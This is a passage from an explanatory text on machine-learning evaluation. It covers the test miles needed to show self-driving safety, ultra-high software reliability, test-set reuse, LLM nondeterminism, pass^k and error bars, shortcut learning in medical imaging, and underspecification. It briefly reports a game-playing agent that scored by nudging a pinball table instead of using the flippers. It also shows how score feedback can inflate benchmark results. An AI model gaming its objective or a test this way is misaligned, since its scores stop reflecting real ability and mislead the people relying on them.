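*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

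That is the easiest of the three tests they consider, because it assumes perfect driving. The second estimates the failure rate to within 20%. The third checks whether the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it's real. All figures below are for 95% confidence.

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
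|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements are harder to detect. If the cars were only 5% safer, the required test distance would rise from 11 billion miles to 215 billion, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". Their figures are somewhat optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles in under two decades.

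The number of years in these estimates depends on the size of the fleet, and 100 cars was more than any company was known to have then. A fleet of 2,500 could cover 275 million miles in six months. But putting that many cars on public roads is much like deploying them, and the aim was to demonstrate safety before deployment. Kalra and Paddock recommend adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies to road testing, but still expect some uncertainty to remain. For crashes and injuries, the table shows that a few million miles of road testing can establish a good deal.

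### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers who build aircraft controls faced this problem decades earlier with handwritten programs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, although the requirement formally excludes software faults. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from just one of the many critical systems on board.

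Under the rule of three, the test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system with that failure rate would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

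Littlewood and Strigini take a Bayesian approach, which calculates how confident an observer should be after seeing the evidence. Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour, so that the chance of surviving t more hours is e^(−λt). An observer who starts with no idea of λ, treating all values as equally likely, and then sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the next t hours a survival probability of

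t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and the same is true of a billion. The chance of lasting a million hours after a clean test of 1,000 is about 0.1%. An observer who started with a favourable opinion of the system could be more confident, but nearly all of that extra confidence would come from the opinion rather than the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants to claim a median life of a million hours after testing for 1,000 must already believe, before the test, that the median life is roughly a million hours.

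One way to try to reduce the testing required is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing bugs from a program had cut its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008 by the sixth stage. They fitted a trend and extended it to the failure probability needed for their ten-hour mission, at ten inputs per second. They would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

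Debugging slows down because testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A tester will almost never find any particular one of these, but a product with many such faults and many users will keep failing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and getting evidence that it hasn't requires another long run without failures.

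Redundancy might also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the machine follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. A modest amount of testing on each version would then support a claim that the whole system fails far less often than any single version.

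Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so that independent failures would coincide at about 10⁻¹⁰, but the true rate of coincidence is 10⁻⁷. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failures, so the engineers would not discover that their estimate was far too low. Experiments are possible at lower levels of reliability. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Littlewood and Strigini add that such excess joint failures would occur even if the teams never made the same mistake for the same reason, because some inputs are harder than others.

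A good record with earlier products doesn't help much either. If a development method has succeeded in all n past projects, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of failure, far above one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini accept that good process and long testing together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

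This reasoning doesn't depend on how a program was made, so it applies equally to learned models. Butler and Finelli note, though, that a system needs far less test time if it receives few inputs in use and runs through them quickly in testing. At one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per input in the test, their million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. An image classifier might well be that quick. But someone also has to determine whether each output is correct, and scans with a reliable diagnosis are much harder to collect by the million than scans without one.

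### Using the same test set again and again

The guarantees so far apply to a model evaluated once on the test set. In practice, research groups run thousands of models on the same public test sets, and developers look at the scores before deciding what to try next.

Testing many models is surprisingly harmless if all of them were finished before anyone saw a score. To be 95% sure that every one of k measured accuracies is within the margin, the tester divides the 5% risk of error among them, and the margin becomes

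ε = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n ).

For 10,000 cases and 1,000 models this is 2.3 points, and for a million models it is 3.0.

Test scores can mislead when a developer uses them to guide the next submission. In a yes/no task whose labels are coin tosses, no model can truly exceed 50%. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 sets of random guesses for the 10,000 test cases and sees only each set's score, never the labels. The best set will probably score about 51.6%. But the developer can also keep every set that scored above 50%, reverse the answers in every set that scored below, and take a majority vote. Each set now agrees with the test labels about 50.4% of the time, and the majority vote of all 1,000 scores about 60%. On fresh cases the same vote is right only half the time, so the test score is off by about 10 points, seven times Hoeffding's margin for a single test.

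Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *The reusable holdout* how an ordinary-looking analysis can go wrong in this way, by choosing features that seem to work on both the training data and the held-out data. As a remedy, they proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out data. It compares a model's results on the training and held-out data. If the two nearly agree, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The guarantee then holds for a very large number of questions, provided that only a limited number of them expose overfitting.

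Few public benchmarks use anything of the kind, so a decade of competition on the same images could have made their scores meaningless. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

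Those drops are large, but they don't fit the pattern expected from overfitting to the test set. If researchers had tuned their models to the old test images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, the models kept nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old test set went with more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues think the new images were probably slightly harder, even though they tried to match the old selection. The old scores were therefore too high as estimates of accuracy on the new images, but they still predicted well which model would do better.

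Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, provides a cleaner comparison. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a contest, but their hidden scores on another part decide the final ranking. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two sets of scores for more than a hundred contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

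The most likely explanation is that most developers aren't trying to exploit the test set. They submit sensible models, many of them similar, and a change that helps on 10,000 cases usually helps on others too. This is reassuring about past practice, but it doesn't guarantee the same in future. It also doesn't apply when test questions leak into a model's training data, because the model may have memorized the answers.

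### When one model gives different answers

The calculations above treat a model as right or wrong about each case, once and for all. A language model can be right about a question on one run and wrong on the next, with its parameters unchanged. (Retraining adds further variation, because it produces a different model.)

Most of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the output should be the same every time, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes. That study had small models repeat standard multiple-choice tests, where it's easy to check whether two answers match,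 and found low consistency.

In practice the output can vary even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He describes prompting a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common one 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

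The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does an enormous number of these additions for every token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which one ranks first, and all the text that follows may change.

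Rounding makes repeated runs differ only if the order of the additions changes. That order can change because a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers instead blame parallel processors for finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation, because the calculations that a language model uses to generate text give identical results when repeated on identical inputs.

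When He's team rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the best version of the new routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Engineers can therefore choose to remove this source of variation, so it does not in principle prevent anyone from repeating a test exactly or proving something about the model.

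The effect of small numerical differences between runs on test scores can range from negligible to large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the batch size and the number and type of processors while always taking the most probable token. Models that reason at length before answering were the most affected, because a small early difference can change all the reasoning that follows. One such model, with 7 billion parameters and distilled from DeepSeek-R1, was tested on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 questions. In a common low-precision number format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.2 points at a batch size of 8 and 12.6 points at a batch size of 32. For two models that don't reason at length, the standard deviation never exceeded 2.7 points.

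In the same experiments, all four models had standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.6 points in that format on a test of 500 mathematics problems. Much of the large variation on the AIME therefore comes from the test being so short that each question is worth 3.3 points. Switching to a number format with more significant digits almost eliminated the variation on the AIME for the two models without long reasoning, but the reasoning models still varied by 2 to 7 points.

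*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines the token probabilities behind the generated text on several kinds of processor. Numerical effects hardly changed probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changed those between 0.2 and 0.8. This fits the formula for these probabilities, in which a small shift d in a token's log-odds changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) × d. That change is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. The size of the effect was similar across models, so the paper concludes that differences in how much their benchmark scores vary are more likely to come from how often their token probabilities fall in the middle range, or from how long their answers are.

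### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An average over single runs does not show this variation. For example, two systems that attempt 100 tasks can both average 90%. The steady system always solves the same 90 tasks and fails the other 10, while the erratic system has a 0.9 probability of solving any task on each attempt. The table shows what happens when each system attempts every task several times.

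| Attempts per task | Steady: solves it every time | Erratic: solves it every time | Steady: solves it at least once | Erratic: solves it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 8 | 90% | 43% | 90% | almost 100% |

Pass^k is the chance of success on all k attempts, and pass@k is the chance of at least one success. Which one matters depends on how the output is used. A programmer with an automatic check for correct code can run the erratic system until something passes, and will eventually solve more tasks than the steady system could. A business that lets the system issue refunds unsupervised cares about pass^k. The steady system has another advantage for the business because staff can learn which tasks it fails and do those themselves.

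Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that a model solves the same task in all k attempts, in *τ-bench*, a test in which a language model handles simulated customer-service requests. GPT-4o, among the strongest models at the time, solved fewer than half the tasks on a single attempt. In the retail part of the test, its pass^8 was below 25%. Later models are far more capable, but a single-attempt average still doesn't measure how consistent they are.

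Nobody can calculate pass^k from the overall average. Raising 90% to the eighth power gives 43%, which is right for the erratic system and badly wrong for the steady one. The tester has to repeat each task, work out a figure for it, and then average over tasks. If a system solves a task in c of n runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

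where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A task solved in nine runs out of ten has 45 pairs of runs, and in 36 of them both succeeded, so its estimated pass^2 is 0.8. Even two runs of each task would reveal a lot about the imaginary systems. The steady one would fail the same ten tasks both times, while the erratic one would on average fail only one task twice.

### Error bars for language-model evaluations

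Repeated runs also affect how precisely a tester knows the average, though not always as much as one might hope. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for language models, treating the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a larger pool of possible questions. There are then two sources of noise, the choice of questions and the model's own randomness. With n questions and K runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

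√( (B + W/K) / n ),

where B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. A 95% error bar extends about two standard errors either way.

The steady and erratic systems are the two extremes. For the erratic system, B is 0 and W is 0.09, so running each of the 100 tasks eight times cuts the standard error from 3 points to about 1. For the steady system, B is 0.09 and W is 0, so the standard error stays at 3 points however often the tester repeats the tasks, and only new tasks would reduce it. A tester who counted the steady system's 800 runs as independent results would report an error bar just over a third of the correct length.

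Related questions cause the same mistake. MGSM, one of Miller's examples, contains grade-school mathematics problems translated into several languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French probably can't solve it in German, so each extra translation adds less information than a new problem would. Miller therefore recommends calculating standard errors from groups of related questions.

To compare models, he recommends looking at the difference on each question. Suppose one model gets 85% of 1,000 questions right and another gets 83%. Treated as two separate samples, the scores differ by 2 points with a standard error of 1.6, so the gap could easily be chance. But the models answered the same questions. If both were right on 810 and both wrong on 130, they differed on only 60, and the first model was right on 40 of those. Comparing them question by question reduces the standard error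 of the difference to 0.8 points, which makes the 2-point lead fairly convincing evidence that the first model is better on questions of this kind. Two published averages aren't enough for this calculation, so developers who want others to be able to check a small lead need to release the result for every question.

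## Can a model score well by relying on the wrong features?

More test cases shorten the error bars, but they don't show why a model's answers are right. The lung-disease detector that responds to a scanner's mark would score well on any test set from the same source, however large. The mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but isn't what the model is meant to learn.

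### How a test rewards a shortcut

A hypothetical test set has 500 people with a lung disease and 500 without it. A shadow on the lung appears in 450 of the sick people and 50 of the healthy ones. One clinic's scanner prints a mark on its images, and that clinic also scanned 450 of the sick people and 50 of the healthy ones. Within each group, the shadow and the mark occur independently.

One detector flags everyone with the shadow and another flags everyone with the mark. A third gives each person a score equal to the number of these two signs they have, and flags anyone with at least one. Later the hospital starts sending half of all patients to the clinic's scanner, whether they are sick or not.

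| Detector | Accuracy before | F1 before | AUC before | Accuracy after | F1 after | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mark | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both signs | 90% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 70% | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Before the change, the first two detectors have identical confusion matrices, so every metric calculated from those matrices is the same for both. The third detector looks best, but after the change it does worse than the detector that uses only the shadow.

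Training also favours the third detector. The logarithmic loss, a common loss function, penalizes a model for giving the true label a low probability. On these data, the lowest average loss is 0.325 with either sign alone and 0.179 with both, so training to lower the loss will tend to produce a model that uses the mark as well as the shadow. These losses would be the same if the mark were the medical sign and the shadow were the accident.

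A model can score well by relying on the wrong features, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify test images with the same layout by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

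Unlike overfitting, a shortcut doesn't lower the score on held-out cases from the same source. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large data sets usually contain many shortcut opportunities. A network's design can affect which shortcuts it can use. A convolutional network couldn't have used location in this example because it detects the same patterns everywhere in an image.

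### The horse classifier

Psychologists knew this problem from experiments with animals. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to subtle facial expressions. He couldn't answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

A famous example in machine learning also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object categories. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that applies a linear rule to a statistical summary of small image patches. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher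 vector classifier.

In hindsight, the second figure looks suspicious, because the Fisher vector classifier scored only 42% to 60% on cats, cows, dogs and sheep, while the network scored 61% to 81%.

To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output score among the pixels of the image and displays the shares as a heatmap. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade of using the benchmark.

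The researchers then edited some photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because they show that the tag itself changed the answer.

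The tag can't explain the whole score, since four-fifths of the horse pictures didn't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps into clusters and found that the classifier also relied on hurdles and other objects from riding competitions. The same technique showed that the neural network partly recognized aeroplanes by the plain blue borders that the software had added to make their photographs square. The team had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye.

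### X-ray models that recognized the source of an image

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1.2%) or Indiana University's network (1.0%). They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH and tested it on new images from all three.

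| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the two hospital systems combined than on either alone. The pooled AUC mostly compares pneumonia patients from Mount Sinai with patients without pneumonia from NIH, and the network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognizing the hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had a pooled AUC of 0.861.

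A separate network trained to recognize the hospital was right about more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two systems. Radiology technicians place a metal token on the patient to show left and right, and the tokens differed between sites. But the network didn't depend on them, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source.

That alone doesn't prove the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. Zech and colleagues tested this by assembling five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and training a new network on each group. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the two hospital systems varied.

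| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When an image's hospital of origin helped predict pneumonia, the networks scored higher on new images from the same hospitals, but the gain disappeared at Indiana. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The evidence that the shortcut raised scores at the original hospitals is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the networks worse at a new one. In the original comparison, the network trained on both hospital systems had the highest AUC at Indiana, above the 0.756 of the network trained only on Mount Sinai and the 0.725 of the one trained only on NIH.

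Training and testing at a single hospital wouldn't rule out shortcuts either. Another network could tell whether a scan came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

Early COVID-19 models had an even worse problem because many researchers took their positive and negative images from separate collections. Any feature that identified the collection therefore also identified the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this set-up with 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays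 from Spain.

The team considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop also remained when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the image, so differing definitions of "positive" didn't explain it.

Heatmaps suggested that the networks were using the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the image edges and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers' influence by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, far more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. They also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones. It altered the markers and borders, but also made the lungs look more diseased. The detectors had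 probably learned a mixture of real signs of disease and shortcuts, like the third detector in the example with the shadow and the mark.

Taking all the images from one region didn't solve the problem. When DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish images, which came from two repositories, performance again dropped on the other data set. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful collection therefore seems to help with those two cues, though a data set without them can still contain others.

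### Surgical ink and chest drains

Some shortcuts come from medical care. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe, using three image sets of 130 lesions each. The markings raised the network's melanoma scores and caused more false alarms on harmless moles, as Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports. This likely happened because doctors are more likely to mark moles that worry them, so ink was more common on melanomas in the training images.

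Chest drains cause a more serious problem. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, about the same as the published result for a similar model.

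A radiologist on the team reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a drain, so that the team could calculate results for each group. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothorax images had a drain, so the treated patients largely determined the overall AUC.

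This split doesn't quite prove that the network was detecting drains, since the treated cases might also have been easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence from models trained on two data sets. The models' confidence in a pneumothorax was consistently higher when a drain was present, even in patients without a pneumothorax.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call unrecognized subgroups of this kind hidden stratification, and not all of them involve a shortcut. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Another model distinguished abnormal from normal bone and joint X-rays with an AUC of 0.91. Its AUC was 0.98 for images with metal implants but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, where the signs were less obvious and the labels less reliable.

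Finding such a subgroup takes a lot of work. The team could label subgroups in advance, but they would miss any they hadn't thought of. Reviewing the errors by eye works only if the reviewer spots the pattern. The team also tried an automatic method, which grouped the test images by the network's internal features and compared the groups' error rates. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the group with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. The method failed to separate the subgroups of bone and joint images.

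*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in more recent models that take both images and text, where good average accuracy can hide very poor results on particular diagnoses. It also warns that some of the NIH images labelled as positive show patients after treatment. Counting a "no" on such an image as a missed diagnosis could understate the model's performance.

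### Answering questions about a missing image

One way to test a model that accepts both text and images is to remove the image and see whether the model still answers correctly. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) did this with 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians had agreed required the image. Most of the six models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still scored well above the 20% expected from random guessing.

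GPT-4o scored 3.4%, or about six correct answers, because it often refused to answer. Refusing to diagnose a patient from a missing scan is surely the best response, but a refusal lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does, so GPT-4o ranks below a random guesser.

The high scores could come from memorized questions, or from having learned which diagnoses are common and which tend to go with the symptoms in the text. They show that some of the model's correct answers on the full test could have come from the text alone, but they don't show that it ignores the image when it has one.

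*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a way to check whether a benchmark's questions give away their answers. A text-only model trains on some of the test questions, then tries to answer the rest without seeing any images. On VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, this training raised the model's score by 17.9 points, so the model was using the wording of the questions or the pattern of answers. Removing suspect questions lowered a fine-tuned model's score without visual input from 44.7 to 32.0 and widened the gap between its scores with and without that input.

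The same training helped little on the MMMU benchmark, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. MMMU requires a lot of subject knowledge, which probably explains more of that score than patterns in the questions do. Images can also contain cues. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of six sets of medical questions, lists visible text and annotations that point to the relevant spot, as well as cues outside the image, such as suspiciously specific answer options.

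Questions with several images allow a partial version of the same shortcut. *ASTERISM* (2026) tested 23 open models on two sets of questions, one that had passed an audit and one that the audit had rejected because a single image, or the question alone, gave the answer. The researchers measured what share of the improvement from seeing all the images remained when a model saw only one. The median share was 78% for the rejected questions and 18% for the others. At those medians, a model that scores 30% with no images and 80% with all of them would score 69% with one image on the rejected questions and 39% on the others.

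Much of that difference is unsurprising, given why the audit rejected those questions. The models' errors are more revealing, because even on questions that needed more than one image, most wrong answers matched an answer the model gave from a single image.

### Is a shortcut wrong if it keeps working?

One could object that a feature is useful if it predicts the disease, even if a radiologist wouldn't use it. The guarantee for same-distribution testing supports this because it holds however the model works. Geirhos and colleagues add that in medicine we may want a model to do better than people, so it shouldn't have to follow human rules. A heatmap that highlights an unexpected part of the body could reveal either a shortcut or a disease sign that doctors have overlooked.

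Part of the disagreement is over what "shortcut" means. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on different data, so a cue that worked everywhere wouldn't count. The practical question is whether the cue still works when people use the model.

In several of the cases above, the wrong feature disappears outside the test data. Photographs of horses outside the benchmark don't have that copyright tag. A clinic testing for COVID-19 would X-ray infected and uninfected patients on the same machine, so the differences between the two collections would disappear. The original test score then no longer applies, so the objection fails.

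In other cases, the cue is still present when the model is used. The Fisher vector classifier recognized boats largely by the water beneath them, which works for almost every boat. It labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane, but that error would probably be tolerable to someone searching a photo library. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a program that scored highly at a pinball video game by nudging the table and never using the flippers. This strategy works in the video game, but a real pinball machine would soon have stopped play because of the nudging.

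A cue can remain predictive without being useful to the person who receives the prediction. As long as pneumonia remains more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH, the pooled AUC of 0.931 correctly describes how well the network ranks patients from the two together. But a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows which hospital she works in, so the AUC of 0.805 matters more to her because it measures how well the network ranks her own patients.

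Good results at a new hospital don't rule out a shortcut, because the same cue may be present there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that the differences in patient position occurred in both of their data sets, and that networks could recognize a patient's sex in images from new hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common in one sex everywhere, a network could score above chance at every hospital by recognizing patients' sex, without detecting signs of the disease.

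Relying on chest drains defeats the purpose of a pneumothorax detector, because doctors insert the drain after they have found the pneumothorax. A detector that flagged every drain and nothing else would find about 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the NIH test set but none of the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. It could do equally well at any hospital where most pneumothorax images show a drain, so testing it on later images or at another such hospital would not expose the flaw. Zech and colleagues warn that an emergency department using such a model might send patients away because they had no drain. The relevant AUC for that department is 0.77, the figure for untreated cases, which nobody could have calculated until a radiologist noticed and labelled the drains.

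## Can models with equal scores have learned different things?

The detector that used the lung shadow and the one that used the scanner's mark had identical confusion matrices, but they disagreed about 180 of the 1,000 people in the test set. Comparing their answers person by person would have revealed the difference. But that comparison can't distinguish two models that agree on every test case. Accuracy, F1, AUC and the Brier score depend only on the true labels and the model's outputs for the test cases, so two models with the same outputs on those cases get the same scores, even if they would behave differently on other inputs.

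Many different models can get the same test result. Suppose a program reads 20 yes-or-no answers from a questionnaire and outputs "yes" or "no". There are 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, possible sets of answers. A test on 10,000 examples leaves at least 1,038,576 of these sets untried, and a rule could give either output for each one. At least 2 to the power of 1,038,576 rules therefore share any given test result. Nearly all of these rules are absurd, and no reasonable training method would return them. Experiments are needed to find out whether real training methods return models that differ in ways that matter.

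*Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with artificial two-dimensional data, in which a support vector machine and a small neural network were both 94% accurate but gave the same answer on only 45% of the space of possible inputs. The paper also compares pruned and unpruned decision trees on 92 real data sets. On several of these, the two trees agreed on more than 80% of the test cases but less than 30% of the input space. These figures probably exaggerate the practical problem, because much of the input space can consist of combinations that never occur, such as a six-year-old with 40 years of work experience.

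### Underspecification and the Rashomon effect

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. If developers check only this performance, arbitrary details can determine which of these models they get.

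Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. At first almost everyone is susceptible, and the number of infected people I grows according to

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I.

Early case counts therefore determine little more than the value of β − 1/D. If that value is 0.2 per day, D = 2.5 days and β = 0.6 per day fit the counts as well as D = 10 and β = 0.3. The first pair implies that infections will peak at about 6% of the population, and the second at about 30%, so the forecast depends on the value of D at which the fitting program starts. A separate study of how long patients stay infectious would help to estimate D, since more counts from the same early weeks would hardly narrow it down.

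The statistician Leo Breiman described this problem in 2001 as the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, sees it as a central challenge for people who want more from a model than accurate predictions. If R(f) is the error rate of model f and f* is the best model of its type, the Rashomon set contains every f with

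R(f) ≤ R(f*) + ε,

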